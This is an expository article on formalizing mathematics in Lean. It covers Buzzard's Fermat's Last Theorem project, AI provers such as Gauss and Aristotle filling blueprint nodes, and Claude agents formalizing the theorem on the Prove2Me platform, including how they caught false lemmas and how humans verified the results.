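The plan splits Fermat's Last Theorem into two main claims. A counterexample to the theorem would produce an elliptic curve (a curve given by a certain kind of cubic equation) with strange properties. A theorem Barry Mazur proved in the 1970s implies that a certain algebraic object attached to this curve cannot break up into smaller ones. The work that began with Wiles implies that it does break up. These conclusions contradict each other, so there is no counterexample. Buzzard's team intends to prove the second claim and to assume Mazur's theorem, whose proof is a 150-page paper.

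Lean has two ways to assume a theorem. In this sketch, `MazurTheorem` stands for the formal statement of Mazur's theorem, and the dots stand for the proofs.

```lean
-- as a condition
theorem flt_of_mazur (h : MazurTheorem) : FermatLastTheorem := ...

-- as an axiom
axiom mazur : MazurTheorem
theorem flt : FermatLastTheorem := ...
```

In the first version, the statement shows that the result is conditional. The second looks like an ordinary proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and a reader learns about the assumption only from the list of axioms. In both cases, Lean certifies that if Mazur's theorem is true as written, Fermat's Last Theorem follows.

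The certificate depends on the assumed statements exactly as written. For example, Mazur's theorem implies that an elliptic curve over the rational numbers has at most 16 rational points of finite order, meaning points that give zero when added to themselves enough times. The largest possible order of such a point is 12. Suppose someone confused the two numbers and assumed that there are at most 12 such points, which is false because some curves have 16. Lean would still accept a correct derivation of Fermat's Last Theorem from this assumption, but it would also accept a derivation of 2 = 5, so the certificate would be worthless.

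People discover that a lemma in a blueprint is false when they try to prove it. Nobody tries to prove an assumed theorem, so somebody has to compare its formal statement, and every definition it uses, with the literature. With a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, people have to check only one short statement about whole numbers. If the proof assumes a list of results from the 1980s, they also have to check the formal statement of each one, and some of those results concern objects whose definitions are very hard to get right.

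The reduction is still worth having because it would certify the newest part of the argument and replace "see the references" with an exact list of what the proof relies on. Contributors could then prove the assumed theorems one at a time without changing the rest of the proof. Until they do, confidence in the full theorem depends on the older literature, which number theorists have used for decades.

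### A faulty lemma from 1965

Within months, the project provided some evidence about how reliable that literature is. The modern proof uses crystalline cohomology, a theory from the 1960s and 1970s. Buzzard's team couldn't just assume the theory, because Lean requires a definition of every object in a statement, and some objects in this proof come from crystalline cohomology.

The definitions begin with divided powers. The exponential function is a sum of terms xⁿ/n!, where n! is the product of the numbers from 1 to n. In some number systems that matter in arithmetic, n! can equal zero, so these terms are undefined. In the 1960s, Norbert Roby developed a theory of objects that behave like xⁿ/n! without division.

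Buzzard describes in *Fermat's Last Theorem — how it's going* (2024) how Antoine Chambert-Loir and María Inés de Frutos-Fernández, while formalizing this theory in the summer of 2024, got stuck on a lemma in a 1965 paper by Roby. Roby's proof of the lemma misquoted an equation from his own 1963 paper, leaving out the tensor product on one side. Tensor products are used here to carry a structure over to a new number system, and the correct equation has one on each side. The lemma appears to be false. Without it, Roby's proof that certain important structures have divided powers fails, and the team couldn't define one of the rings it needed.

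Neither Buzzard nor Chambert-Loir thought crystalline cohomology itself was in danger. Mathematicians had used it so heavily since the 1970s that a real problem would have come to light, and every expert Buzzard spoke to agreed. But however sure experts are that a proof can be repaired, Lean won't accept it until someone repairs it.

Buzzard mentioned the problem to a colleague, and word reached the number theorist Brian Conrad. A few hours later, Conrad found another proof of the result they needed in the appendix of a book by Pierre Berthelot and Arthur Ogus. When Buzzard later told Ogus that this appendix had saved the project, Ogus replied that it contained several errors, though he thought he knew how to fix them. By the end of 2024, de Frutos-Fernández and Chambert-Loir had apparently resolved all the problems.

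The experts were right that the theory would survive, but they were relying on decades of successful use rather than on the published proof, which had contained an error for nearly sixty years. This gives some reassurance that the results Buzzard plans to assume are true, but less that their published proofs are correct. Buzzard concluded that mathematicians document their subject badly, with too much "known to the experts" and not written down correctly anywhere.

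### The project in 2026

Buzzard and his collaborators spent most of 2025 on automorphic forms, highly symmetric functions that are central to the Fermat proof. They defined a space of these functions and proved that it is finite-dimensional, so finitely many of them generate all the others. Mathematicians knew this in the 1960s, so the project could have assumed it, but Buzzard felt that some of the main objects in the Fermat proof should be in Mathlib, where other people could use them. By April 2026 the finite-dimensionality proof contained no `sorry`, and the team was moving its main definitions and results into the library.

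He spent the first part of 2026 writing out the top level of the argument. In a series of lectures, he reduced Fermat's Last Theorem to results from the 1980s and one newer ingredient, a modularity lifting theorem descended from Wiles's central result. He planned to prove that theorem on paper in three more lectures. Then he or his doctoral student Andrew Yang, who had already made some progress, would start on the formal proof. A new blueprint would begin with Fermat's Last Theorem and let readers open each node to see what it depends on.

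Buzzard expected that contributors to this stage would probably need to be at least doctoral students in number theory. In Tao's project, someone from outside the field could work on a lemma because its statement used ideas that they knew or could learn quickly. In the Fermat project, a volunteer might need years of study to understand what a lemma says, because splitting a proof into small pieces makes each proof shorter without making the concepts easier.

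In April Buzzard was confident of reaching his goal by 2029 but could not see how to formalize the entire proof by then. By September Anthropic's AI agents had formalized a complete proof, building partly on the Imperial College code. Their version follows the argument from the 1990s, so nobody has yet formalized the modern proof. In *FLT* (2026), a post on his Xena blog, Buzzard congratulated the company and said his own project would continue.

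## AI provers at work inside human blueprints

AI could contribute little to the Lean projects of 2023. Kontorovich (2025), in *The Shape of Math To Come*, recalls that no AI system that year could earn a single point at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, paired with a geometry program, came within one point of a gold medal. Several systems reached gold level in 2025. *How Aristotle Achieved its IMO Gold Medal-Level Performance* describes one of them, a prover built by the start-up Harmonic. By then AI provers, systems that write formal proofs, had begun working on blueprints.

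### How a prover works on a node

Kontorovich uses arithmetic to explain why AI-written mathematics needs a checker. If a system gets each step right 99% of the time, it will get a 1,000-step proof right about 0.004% of the time. If a checker tests every step and the system retries each one that fails, it can finish the proof in about 1,010 attempts at individual steps.

A blueprint node comes close to this arrangement. Someone has already fixed its statement in Lean, so the prover can't prove an easier one instead. The blueprint lists the results the proof should use and usually sketches the argument. Lean then accepts or rejects each attempt, so nobody has to read it.

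Take `even_of_even_sq` from the blueprint for √2, which says that if m² is even, so is m. Mathlib has a theorem called `Nat.even_pow`, by which mⁿ is even exactly when m is even and n is not zero. A prover might first try to apply it directly:

```lean
theorem even_of_even_sq (m : ℕ) (h : Even (m ^ 2)) : Even m := by
  exact Nat.even_pow.mp h
```

Lean rejects this. Its error message reports that the term proves `Even m ∧ 2 ≠ 0`, while the statement asks only for `Even m`. That is enough to repair the proof, because the prover just has to take the left half:

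```lean
  exact (Nat.even_pow.mp h).left
```

The prover may fail many times on a harder node. If it can't prove `no_solution`, a person or an AI system can split the node into two lemmas. The first is that if m² = 2n², then m is even, and the second is that n is then even too. Both are easier to prove than the original node, which follows from them. The original node's statement hasn't changed, so the rest of the plan stays the same.

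Kontorovich's arithmetic assumes that each failure is random, but a prover will fail every time on a false lemma. When a prover keeps failing on a node, somebody has to find out whether the lemma is too hard or false.

### Gauss and the strong prime number theorem

The prime number theorem estimates the number of primes below a large number x, and its stronger forms limit the error more tightly. Kontorovich and Tao started a volunteer project on it in January 2024. By April they had the weak form and were approaching a "medium" form, where the error is smaller than x by a factor of about exp(c(log x)^(1/10)) for some constant c. The strong form replaces 1/10 with 1/2. If c is 1 and x has 4,343 digits, the medium factor is about 12 and the strong factor is about 10⁴³.

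Kontorovich (2024) wrote in *Update* that his planned route to the strong form would require so much extra complex analysis (calculus with complex numbers) that it had become too much of a detour. The volunteers included software engineers with a few free hours at weekends. In the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), Kontorovich describes slow progress until a workshop, where participants worked through the remaining goals in five eight-hour days.

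In September 2025 the start-up Math, Inc. announced that its AI agent Gauss had formalized the strong Prime Number Theorem in three weeks. The formalization has about 25,000 lines and 1,100 theorems and definitions, according to the company's *The strong Prime Number Theorem*. People wrote the blueprint, although a language model supplied some of its informal proofs, according to Poiroux (2025), who answered Lean users' questions in *Math, Inc, and Gauss discussion*. Gauss wrote the Lean statements and proofs in four of the main files. The company adapted three more from the volunteer project, changing a few statements and using Gauss to repair the proofs.

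Gauss proved all the new nodes, but people had to rewrite some of them first. When it could not prove a node, it produced an analysis of why. Sometimes the step was too big, the Lean statement was wrong, or the blueprint itself was wrong. Mathematicians then corrected the text or added intermediate lemmas, and one node, `I_is_antiderivative`, ended up with its own dependency graph. Gauss needed less of this help as it approached the final theorem. Adam Topaz was impressed by the result but thought it generous to call the blueprint "high-level", since most of its lemmas were steps that an ordinary proof would leave out.

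Another risk of letting the prover write the statements was that it could get a lemma wrong and still prove it. Jason Rute, another participant, gave the example of a lemma meant to be ½ < 1. If Lean treats the numbers as whole numbers, it rounds 1/2 down to 0, and the lemma becomes 0 < 1, which is true and easy to prove but useless to anyone who needs the fraction. Poiroux confirmed that such errors had happened a few times. In later proofs, Gauss sometimes skipped the bad lemma and sometimes used it. People checked the critical statements by hand.

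Rute also objected to comparing Gauss's three weeks with the volunteers' 18 months, because many of the volunteers had joined to learn Lean. He worried that AI companies would keep "scooping" such projects, and asked Buzzard how he would feel if it happened to his Fermat project. "I would be elated!" Buzzard replied, though he doubted that these systems could handle definitions. Rute had counted only about 30 definitions in Gauss's code, all basic, and didn't think the approach would scale to Fermat's Last Theorem yet, but Anthropic's agents had formalized the theorem a year later.

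### Aristotle and AlphaProof in a volunteer project

In January 2026 Tao opened a new part of the prime number project to volunteers and whatever provers they wanted to use. In *Update on tertiary estimate projects*, Tao (2026) describes the aim as formalizing and connecting explicit estimates, which replace "some constant" in a theorem with an actual number. One early task was to show that, for large n, the least common multiple of the numbers from 1 to n is not highly abundant, meaning that some smaller number has divisors with at least as large a sum.

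Tao (2026) reported in *Explicit estimates, outstanding tasks v2* that contributors had nearly finished this task in just over 24 hours. On one node, Aristotle found a counterexample with n = 9. A disproof is almost as useful as a proof to whoever maintains a plan, because it shows that the statement needs repair and that trying to prove it as written would waste effort.

AlphaProof closed another node very quickly, but its correct proof was of a mistranslated inequality. Tao had used GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, to translate the inequality from the blueprint into Lean. The translation used whole-number division in several places, so Lean evaluated the exponent in n^(3/2) as 1. For n = 100, this makes the term 100 instead of 1,000. In *A small cautionary tale with autoformalization*, Tao (2026) took the blame for not reviewing Copilot's statement carefully enough.

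The two errors had very different effects because a prover gets stuck on a false statement but can prove a true one that nobody intended. People are more likely to notice an unintended statement when they struggle with the proof themselves, so faster provers make it more important to review statements before handing them out.

Some nodes were stuck because Mathlib lacked the theory they needed. *Formalizing Riemann-Stieltjes theory* (Helfgott, 2026) describes one such gap, in Riemann–Stieltjes integration, which generalizes the ordinary integral. Without it, contributors couldn't prove a standard estimate that was holding up work in more than one place. Helfgott, a number theorist, filled the gap mostly with Aristotle. For another topic, he used ChatGPT to turn screenshots of a textbook into LaTeX, proofread the text and gave it to Aristotle, which formalized two passages almost word for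 word and corrected a harmless typo. In *Formalizing Wheeden-Zygmund via Aristotle* (2026), Helfgott suggested that the book was written at the right level of detail. A good blueprint helps a prover by providing that level of detail.

Provers also let newcomers contribute proofs they found hard to clean up. De Groot (2026), in *Aristotle as solver for mu_pnt and mu_pnt_alt*, used Aristotle on open nodes but called the outcome "quite an ugly solve" and, being new to Lean, struggled to improve it. He also had to move code between versions of Lean, because Aristotle ran on 4.24 while the project used 4.26. By late February the project had reached 4.28, and Aristotle was still on 4.24. Monticone (2026), in *How I use Aristotle*, published a workflow for handling the mismatch, since contributors couldn't run the prover directly on a file.

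Tao planned for AI in this project from the start. In *The integrated explicit analytic number theory network* (2026), he argued that its formalization tasks were unlikely to compete with existing human-led projects, so he could use more AI than he would normally recommend. Math, Inc. sponsors the project, according to IPAM's *Integrated Explicit Analytic Number Theory network*.

### An AI system that also writes the plan

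Zhu and colleagues tested LeanArchitect, the tool that reads a blueprint's graph from the code, on Taylor's theorem for functions of several variables. The theorem approximates a function near a point by a polynomial and gives an exact formula for the error. Mathlib had only one-dimensional versions.

OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro wrote an informal proof, divided it into lemmas and stated them in Lean, with `sorry` in place of each proof. Aristotle proved as many as it could. GPT-5 Pro then revised the plan around the unproved lemmas, and Aristotle tried again. After this second round, the only lemmas left unproved were the three that used the wrong notion of derivative.

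The mistake is easy to make. Mathlib's `deriv` uses a function's values on both sides of a point, and by convention returns 0 if the function has no derivative there. The plan dealt with functions on an interval, where only one side matters at each end. Suppose f(x) = x between 0 and 1, and f(x) = 0 for negative x. At x = 0 the slope is 0 on the left and 1 on the right, so f has no derivative there and `deriv` returns 0. The correct notion, `derivWithin`, uses only values inside the interval and returns 1. Zhu and colleagues corrected the statements, which made the lemmas true, and proved the last three by hand.

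GPT-5 Pro had missed this mistake when asked to refine the plan. Zhu and colleagues attribute this partly to the feedback it got, which was little more than a list of unproved lemmas. They suggest that provers should also return counterexamples or identify missing lemmas. Still, the graph had narrowed the problem to three nodes, and everything Aristotle had proved remained usable.

### Gauss finishes the sphere-packing project

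The sphere-packing problem is to find the largest fraction of space that equal spheres can fill without overlapping. In 2016 Maryna Viazovska proved that in eight dimensions this fraction is π⁴/384, or about 25%, and that an arrangement called the E₈ lattice achieves it. In early 2024 she began formalizing the proof with Sidharth Hariharan, then an undergraduate. Viazovska wrote the first blueprint. Chris Birkbeck, Seewoo Lee, Gareth Ma and Bhavik Mehta joined them, and the team opened the project to volunteers in June 2025.

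AI companies took an interest that autumn. Harmonic gave the team access to Aristotle, and contributors submitted several of its proofs. Math, Inc. showed that Gauss had filled 30 `sorry` placeholders, including a version of an integral the team had struggled with for months. The Sphere Packing Project's maintainers received some of these proofs, then heard nothing more from the company and assumed it had lost interest.

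The team also tried to organize a fair test of several systems, giving each the same three tasks, a fixed time limit, and only the project's code and Mathlib as context. Just one company was willing and able to take part, so the team postponed the test.

On 30 January 2026, Math, Inc.'s chief executive, Jesse Han, met Hariharan in Pittsburgh and asked for help with the 24-dimensional case. Hariharan suggested finishing dimension 8 first, but Han told him that Gauss had already done it.

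Gauss finished the proof in five days. *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8*, by Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues, reports that it expanded about 20,000 lines of Lean to 80,000 and later cut them to 60,000. People had written the blueprint, the key definitions and the statement of the main theorem. Gauss proved everything still missing, which the team had expected to take another six months, according to Math, Inc.'s *Completing the formal proof of higher-dimensional sphere packing* (2026). In Hariharan's *Discussion for Autoformalization* (2026), Poiroux said that nobody had changed the blueprint or given Gauss any mathematical hints. Five months earlier, the prime number theorem had required both blueprint changes and hints.

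The team could accept the result without trusting Gauss or the company, even though Poiroux wouldn't share the history of how Gauss had produced the code. The maintainers checked that Gauss hadn't altered any of their definitions, that the proof used only Lean's standard axioms, and that nothing in the code made Lean accept an invalid proof. They also ran the code through a separate checking program. Months later, the team was still investigating how closely Gauss's proof followed the blueprint, which doesn't affect whether the theorem is proved but matters to anyone who wants to learn from the proof.

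Gauss then formalized the 24-dimensional theorem in two weeks. Poiroux told Scientific American, in *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians’ work*, that his company had given Gauss "the paper, nothing else" and received about 120,000 lines of Lean. Gauss did not start entirely from scratch, since the result builds on the eight-dimensional one. But nobody had written a blueprint for the 24-dimensional theorem, so by early 2026 a prover could sometimes work without one.

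### How the team received it

The maintainers were shocked. Hariharan told Scientific American that they had put two years into the project, and that a student had planned to base an undergraduate thesis on part of it. Poiroux said his small team had stopped communicating because it was busy improving Gauss, and that in the excitement it hadn't fully considered the consequences. Jeremy Avigad, Hariharan's doctoral adviser, is harsher in *Mathematicians in the Age of AI* (2026). He calls what the company did "drive-by proving", a term he borrows from Matthew Ballard, and writes that it chose to work in secret for a splashy result.

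Avigad describes two worries about the announcement. Math, Inc. might present the result as a success for AI alone, although Gauss had relied on almost two years of planning and code by people mostly early in their careers. It might also declare the project finished. Nobody had doubted Viazovska's theorem, so Avigad considers the formal proof on its own "close to worthless". The team wanted to understand the mathematics better and build a library that others could use, but few people would bother to clean up the code once someone else had taken the credit.

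Members of the Lean community helped the team negotiate, and in February the two sides announced the result together. Math, Inc. credited the team and promised to help improve the code. The later conference paper lists six project members and Poiroux as authors and credits Gauss with the final stages. Avigad called the community "cautiously optimistic".

### Proofs that pass but are hard to use

Gauss's code needed a lot of work. Hariharan and colleagues found some proofs that ran to hundreds of lines and others of facts as trivial as 4 = 2 + 2. Gauss repeated similar arguments where a person would have written one reusable lemma, and it proved special cases of theorems that Mathlib already had. Generating the proof was easier than cutting it from 80,000 lines to 60,000. Three days after the announcement, the project's main branch still had a `sorry` under the main theorem because the maintainers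 hadn't merged Gauss's code.

Definitions were the weakest part. Birkbeck asked Codex, another AI system, to list the new ones, and it found 161. On a quick look, most were basic, such as a name for the right half of the complex plane, and had almost no lemmas about them. Mathematicians normally prove such lemmas so that later proofs can use a definition without unpacking it each time. In the one exception Birkbeck found, Gauss had defined the "width" of a certain kind of group and proved some basic facts about it, but Mathlib already had a more general version.

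Birkbeck thought AI systems still had difficulty doing things more generally than their immediate goal required. He has since set up AINTLIB, a number theory library in which Claude agents continuously clean up, generalize and split results.

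## How AI agents formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

Mathematicians had written the blueprints for most of the proofs that Gauss and Aristotle worked on. In August 2026 Anthropic gave its Claude agents the harder task of dividing the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into lemmas themselves, stating each lemma in Lean and proving it. The agents started in the early hours of 7 August and finished at 10 pm on 17 August, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, a timeline with excerpts from their reasoning. Claude chose most of the excerpts, and Anthropic hasn't independently checked the mathematics in them.

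People gave the agents one line of Lean, the statement of the theorem. The agents followed a 1995 account of Wiles's proof, written by Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Richard Taylor. The account is 154 pages long and relies on a lot of earlier work. The agents built on Mathlib and adapted 106 files from the Imperial College project and from flt-regular, which had already formalized the theorem for exponents called regular primes, including every odd prime below 37. Buzzard points out on his Xena blog that the agents needed flt-regular's result because their main argument works only for prime exponents of at least 17.

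The finished proof is about 13 million lines long and has 29,511 theorems, plus about 533,000 small lemmas inside the proof files. The agents produced about six billion output tokens (words or pieces of words), or roughly 200,000 for each theorem. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* puts the cost of these tokens at $300,000, about $10 a theorem, based on the list price of a comparable public model. Anthropic's actual cost is unknown because it used an internal model.

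### The argument in outline

Earlier formalizations covered exponent 4 and the odd primes below 17. Every other exponent is a multiple of one of these or of a larger prime, so it remains to rule out solutions to aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ for primes p of at least 17. A solution would define an elliptic curve, y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ), called the Frey curve. Some of its points give zero when added to themselves p times, and Mazur's work shows that this collection of points, with its symmetries, cannot break up into smaller ones. Wiles's argument shows that the curve is modular, which means that a highly symmetric function called a modular form encodes how many solutions the curve's equation has in the arithmetic of remainders modulo each prime. The argument starts with the points that give zero when added to themselves three times, for which a theorem of Langlands and Tunnell supplies a modular form. A "modularity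 lifting" argument then extends the result to the whole curve. If the points for 3 are unsuitable, the proof uses those for 5 instead. Every modular form has a level, a whole number that roughly measures its complexity. Ribet's theorem shows that the collection of points for p must also come from a modular form of level 2. No form of the required kind has level 2, so a, b and c cannot exist.

### Why the first attempts failed

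In its announcement of the proof, Anthropic says that several early attempts started well, but the agents soon lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. DAPLab, a Columbia University research group, adds that the agents repeated one another's work.

The final proof is some 700,000 lines long, and the failed attempts still supplied about 7% of it, not counting boilerplate. The agents could evidently already prove lemmas, but they lacked a reliable way to know which lemmas the project needed and which were already finished. The eleven days don't include the time spent on these attempts.

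The agents then moved to Prove2Me, a platform that the Anthropic researcher Tianyi Peng had designed with collaborators at Columbia. It keeps a shared graph of statements that agents can use to see what to prove next without remembering the whole project. It stores statements and proofs in separate files, so agents can work in parallel and Lean has less to recompile. Each statement also has a description in ordinary language, which agents can search to avoid rewriting a lemma that has already been proved.

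### How Prove2Me divides a theorem

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Prove2Me* why they didn't simply ask agents to fill in each `sorry` in a shared set of files. Changing a lemma forces Lean to recompile every file that depends on it. Agents editing the same files also interfere with one another, and merging all their changes through a single queue gets slower as more agents join.

On Prove2Me, an agent posts a statement with `sorry` under it, and any agent can then submit a proof as a separate file. The proof can import other statements from the platform, even unproved ones. Chen and colleagues call a proof that does this a proof-sketch. The short Lean proof that √2 is irrational, which cites two lemmas, would become one if its author renamed the theorem `solution` and imported the lemmas from the platform:

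```lean
import Theorems.Thm_lowest_terms
import Theorems.Thm_no_solution
```

The platform checks that `solution` has exactly the type of the posted theorem and that the submission contains no `sorry` of its own. If `lowest_terms` and `no_solution` are still unproved, they become separate tasks. An agent can prove either one without downloading the theorem that uses it. Once both are proved, the platform marks the theorem as proved.

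Nobody can edit a statement after posting it, because a change could break the proofs that import it. If an agent posted `no_solution` without its condition on common factors, another agent could submit a disproof (a Lean proof of the negation). The first agent would then have to post a new statement with the condition and a new proof-sketch that uses it.

Something similar happened when contributors formalized Hao Huang's proof of the sensitivity conjecture, a result about networks shaped like many-dimensional cubes. One agent sketched a proof that relied on a lemma called `gotsman_linial`, which a second agent disproved. The first agent added the missing boundary condition, and the corrected lemma completed that branch of the proof.

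For public projects, a person must approve the main theorem, the definitions it needs and a list of milestone lemmas. The agents handle everything below that. Chen and colleagues argue that this is safe because an intermediate lemma matters only if it helps prove one of the approved statements. They also cite an audit that gives reason not to trust AI-written statements on their own, since only about 43% of the proved statements were faithful to the intended mathematics.

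The person approving a statement doesn't have to read Lean. A separate agent translates the formal statement and its definitions back into ordinary mathematics without seeing the source, and the person then compares the translation with that source. In an example about products of whole numbers, the translation showed that the formal statement also covered n = 0 and allowed an empty set of factors, whose product is 1.

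Contributors completed several projects this way in June and July 2026. Chen and colleagues compare four of them with a combinatorics textbook that another team had formalized using a swarm of agents.

| Project | Lines of Lean | Agents | Days | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact matrix completion (paper) | 81,000 | 9 | 16 | $600 |
| Sipser–Gács–Lautemann theorem | 55,000 | 3 | 8 | $400 |
| Bandit algorithms (textbook) | 151,000 | 6 | 13 | $400 |
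| Linear optimization (textbook) | 17,000 | 4 | 7 | $200 |
| Algebraic combinatorics (textbook, other team) | 130,000 | 30,000 | 7 | $100,000 |

The costs aren't comparable because the Prove2Me figures are based on an assumed $200 monthly subscription per person, while the other team's figure is an estimate at metered prices. The Prove2Me projects also used newer models, and Chen and colleagues say they can't separate the effect of better models from that of the platform.

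Anthropic's researchers also ran a small project in which agents, using three personal subscriptions, took three days to formalize Vinogradov's theorem that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. According to DAPLab, the platform had 186 projects by September.

### How the agents planned

In the Fermat run, dozens of agents used the graph to choose tasks and add new ones. An agent that found a statement too hard could split it into smaller ones that other agents could take on. The agents proved about 2,100 theorems by the end of the second day and more than 10,000 by the sixth.

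The agents also estimated how long each part would take, often badly. On the morning of day 5, they estimated in their shared plan that the rest of Mazur's argument would take one to three weeks. At about 3:30 that afternoon they cut the estimate to between a few days and a week, and they finished at about 9:40 that evening. On day 10 an agent received a statement about symmetric functions that another agent had marked "weeks". It completed the step in two hours and sixteen minutes with a 7,300-line proof, which Lean accepted on the first try. The agent attributed this to an earlier proof of its own that "already contained the hard representation theory in disguise."

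An estimate could also be too low. On day 4 an agent reviewed a lemma that another agent had estimated would take a few days, and saw that its proof would need Ribet's theorem, which the project had estimated would take months. It found a shortcut for the Frey curve, but the lemma covered a wider class of curves, for which the shortcut failed. As with the parity lemma for √2, somebody had to decide how general the statement should be. A week later the agents completed the case of Ribet's theorem that they needed, so the estimate of months was too high.

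Sometimes the agents planned by finding a different proof. On day 5 an agent had to classify certain objects on a curve made of two lines glued together at several points. When its usual method failed, it described each object by its part on each line, plus instructions for gluing the parts together. The parts were easy to describe, which made the problem manageable. On day 10 an agent replaced a statement that would have required hard analysis. The new version was algebraic, and its proof could use results the team already had.

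On day 7, the number of proved theorems below Fermat's Last Theorem in the graph suddenly fell. The agents had changed the graph's dependencies, so the final theorem no longer depended on some statements they had already proved. By the end, they had proved about 30,300 theorems, and the final proof uses 29,511 of them. About 800, fewer than 3%, went unused. This doesn't count attempts that never produced a proof, and the theorems that the final proof uses include a lot of duplication.

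The graph also let agents finish steps of the argument before the results those steps relied on. On day 9, agents had finished all sixteen steps of one part, the Eichler–Shimura congruence, but the steps still depended on a single open result. Ribet's theorem and the modularity lifting step remained open until the last minute of the run. At 10 pm on day 11, an agent proved the last open statement, and within seconds the platform marked Ribet's theorem, the modularity lifting step and Fermat's Last Theorem as proved.

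The platform had checked each proof only against the statements it imported. That evening, a staff member asked in the team's chat whether the whole theorem was formalized. A Claude agent replied that the accurate description was "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check". The team's end-to-end checks over the next two days confirmed the result.

### False lemmas

Before trying to prove a statement formally, the agents usually had other agents check by ordinary mathematical reasoning that it was true. On day 2, for example, Claude reviewed a claim that the curve y² + y = x³ + x² − 9x − 15 has exactly two points with rational coordinates, apart from the point at infinity. It substituted (5, 9) and (5, −10) into the equation and got 90 on both sides each time. It relied on the work of the mathematician John Cremona for the claim that there are no others.

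Anthropic reports that such reviews caught several false statements early, and the timeline describes a few mistakes in detail. On day 3, an agent had planned a proof that relied on the coefficients of certain infinite series having bounded denominators. After another agent objected, the first worked through an example, found powers of p growing without limit in the denominators, and dropped the plan. It noted that the lemma might still be true, so the team needed a new proof but not necessarily a new statement.

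On day 9, at 10:10 am, an agent found that a statement the team called K1 was false as written. The agents corrected it, repaired the branch of the proof that depended on it, and had proved the whole branch by 12:54 pm. The agent's note refers to the third edition of one statement in the branch and the sixth version of another, so the agents had probably revised this part of the plan several times.

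A reviewer could also miss a false statement. On the morning of day 11, Claude reported that it had approved a "model domination" lemma that turned out to be false. Before anyone had started on a proof, another agent found a counterexample by calculating a case that the first reviewer had only argued about in words.

That evening, about an hour and a half before the end, an agent objected to another lemma that Claude had approved. The lemma concerned two maps, f and g, that give the same result when their outputs are multiplied by some whole number. Claude had concluded that f and g must be equal, but they can differ. For example, suppose f leaves every angle θ unchanged and g adds 180°. Doubling the outputs gives 2θ and 2θ + 360°, which are the same direction.

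Claude had confused the order of the steps. If the doubling came before f and g, the conclusion would hold, because every angle is double some other angle, so maps that agree on all doubled angles agree everywhere. The lemma would also have been true if it had required both maps to respect addition, but its author had left out this condition, which g does not meet. Claude found both mistakes and decided to post a correction. Less than three hours earlier, it had noticed itself making the same cancellation error in another calculation.

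None of these mistakes could have led Lean to accept a false theorem, because no agent could have proved the false lemmas. But agents could have wasted a lot of time trying to prove them, and agents on other branches would have kept building on them. A reviewer that calculates an example can keep many provers from attempting a false lemma.

Anthropic doesn't report how many statements the agents reviewed or how many false ones they approved, so these episodes don't give an error rate. All the agents also ran on the same model, so they might have missed some of the same errors.

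### How much people steered

Anthropic describes the run as largely autonomous. According to its timeline, people sometimes commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but wrote no mathematics or Lean beyond the goal. The announcement quotes two of Peng's messages, "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority" and a request to push Mazur's theorem "to be done soon".

The message about the Jacobian does contain some mathematical judgement. A Jacobian is a geometric object built from a curve. Mathematicians can construct it with complex numbers or algebraically, as a scheme, which also works over other number systems. Peng told the agents which foundation to build early. On day 6 a human reviewer also commented on which of Mazur's arguments the agents had used. Claude reread the finished part and agreed that it followed Mazur's 1977 paper, not the 1978 paper that Claude believed people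 usually cite.

People also chose the theorem, built the software around the agents, and moved the project to Prove2Me after the earlier failures. Anthropic hasn't published all the messages to the agents, so outsiders can't tell how much time the advice saved. In November the company said the August run had relied on "direction from a researcher".

That description comes from *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026), which also reports a second run without Prove2Me or a researcher's steering. The second run took 1,000 agents 28.7 hours. They used a third as many output tokens as in the first run and wrote a proof one-seventh as long. One agent led the other 999, and they claimed tasks and shared notes through an ordinary database. The lead received 19 automatic messages that reminded it of the time remaining and encouraged it to continue.

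Prove2Me was one of several differences between the failed and successful attempts in the August project, though The Next Web treats it as the only one. Anthropic had also introduced a new multi-agent harness, and the successful run could reuse the failed attempts' work. The November result suggests that agents need some shared record of the project, which a general-purpose database can provide. However, the November agents ran on a newer model and started with much more help.

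### What the agents decided for themselves

The November team started with most of the top level of a plan. Anthropic gave it the final theorem and 59 milestones to prove, along with the definitions these statements needed, a one-sentence outline of the classical route and 47 proved lemmas from the August project. The team had to break the milestones down but didn't have to find them, so the experiment is better evidence that agents can organize themselves around a good plan than that they can write one.

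In August the agents did more of the planning. They stated nearly 30,000 theorems, including results about objects that Mathlib had never defined, and the statements fit together well enough to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. Buzzard, who had doubted that such systems could handle definitions, now says that AI-written formalizations are "robust enough to be built upon", since later layers of this proof depend on earlier ones.

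The broad plan still came from people. The opening reduction follows the Imperial College blueprint, and Darmon, Diamond and Taylor had already divided the rest into Mazur's theorem, the Langlands–Tunnell theorem, modularity lifting and Ribet's theorem. The agents also used what they recalled from the literature. While checking the modularity lifting step, Claude recalled that the prime 5 needs special care, reconstructed the reason and confirmed that the usual argument covers that case. The agents' own decisions were mostly about how to state each result in Lean, which special case was enough, and how to fill the gaps that a paper leaves to its readers.

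Buzzard thinks the proof follows the early literature faithfully and, as mathematics, "adds nothing". Anthropic also contrasts it with AI work on the Riemann hypothesis, which produced new mathematics. A known proof makes planning much easier. The agents knew from the start that the main theorems in their plan were true and that together they implied the goal. If a lemma was false, they could assume that somebody had stated it badly and look for the right version. Someone planning an unknown proof has to consider that the whole approach may be wrong. The proof Wiles announced in 1993 had a gap that took him a year to repair, and he nearly gave up.

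## The classification of finite simple groups and the errors that formalization found

The proof of the classification of finite simple groups also had a gap when mathematicians first thought it was complete, and the gap took 21 years to close. The proof is widely considered the longest that people have ever written. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) puts it at roughly 15,000 pages, in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. In October 2026 Axiom Math, a company that builds AI provers, announced that its agents had formalized the whole proof in Lean in 24 days. The agents found hundreds of errors in the published work, including one that broke the proof of a theorem the classification depends on.

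### What the theorem classifies

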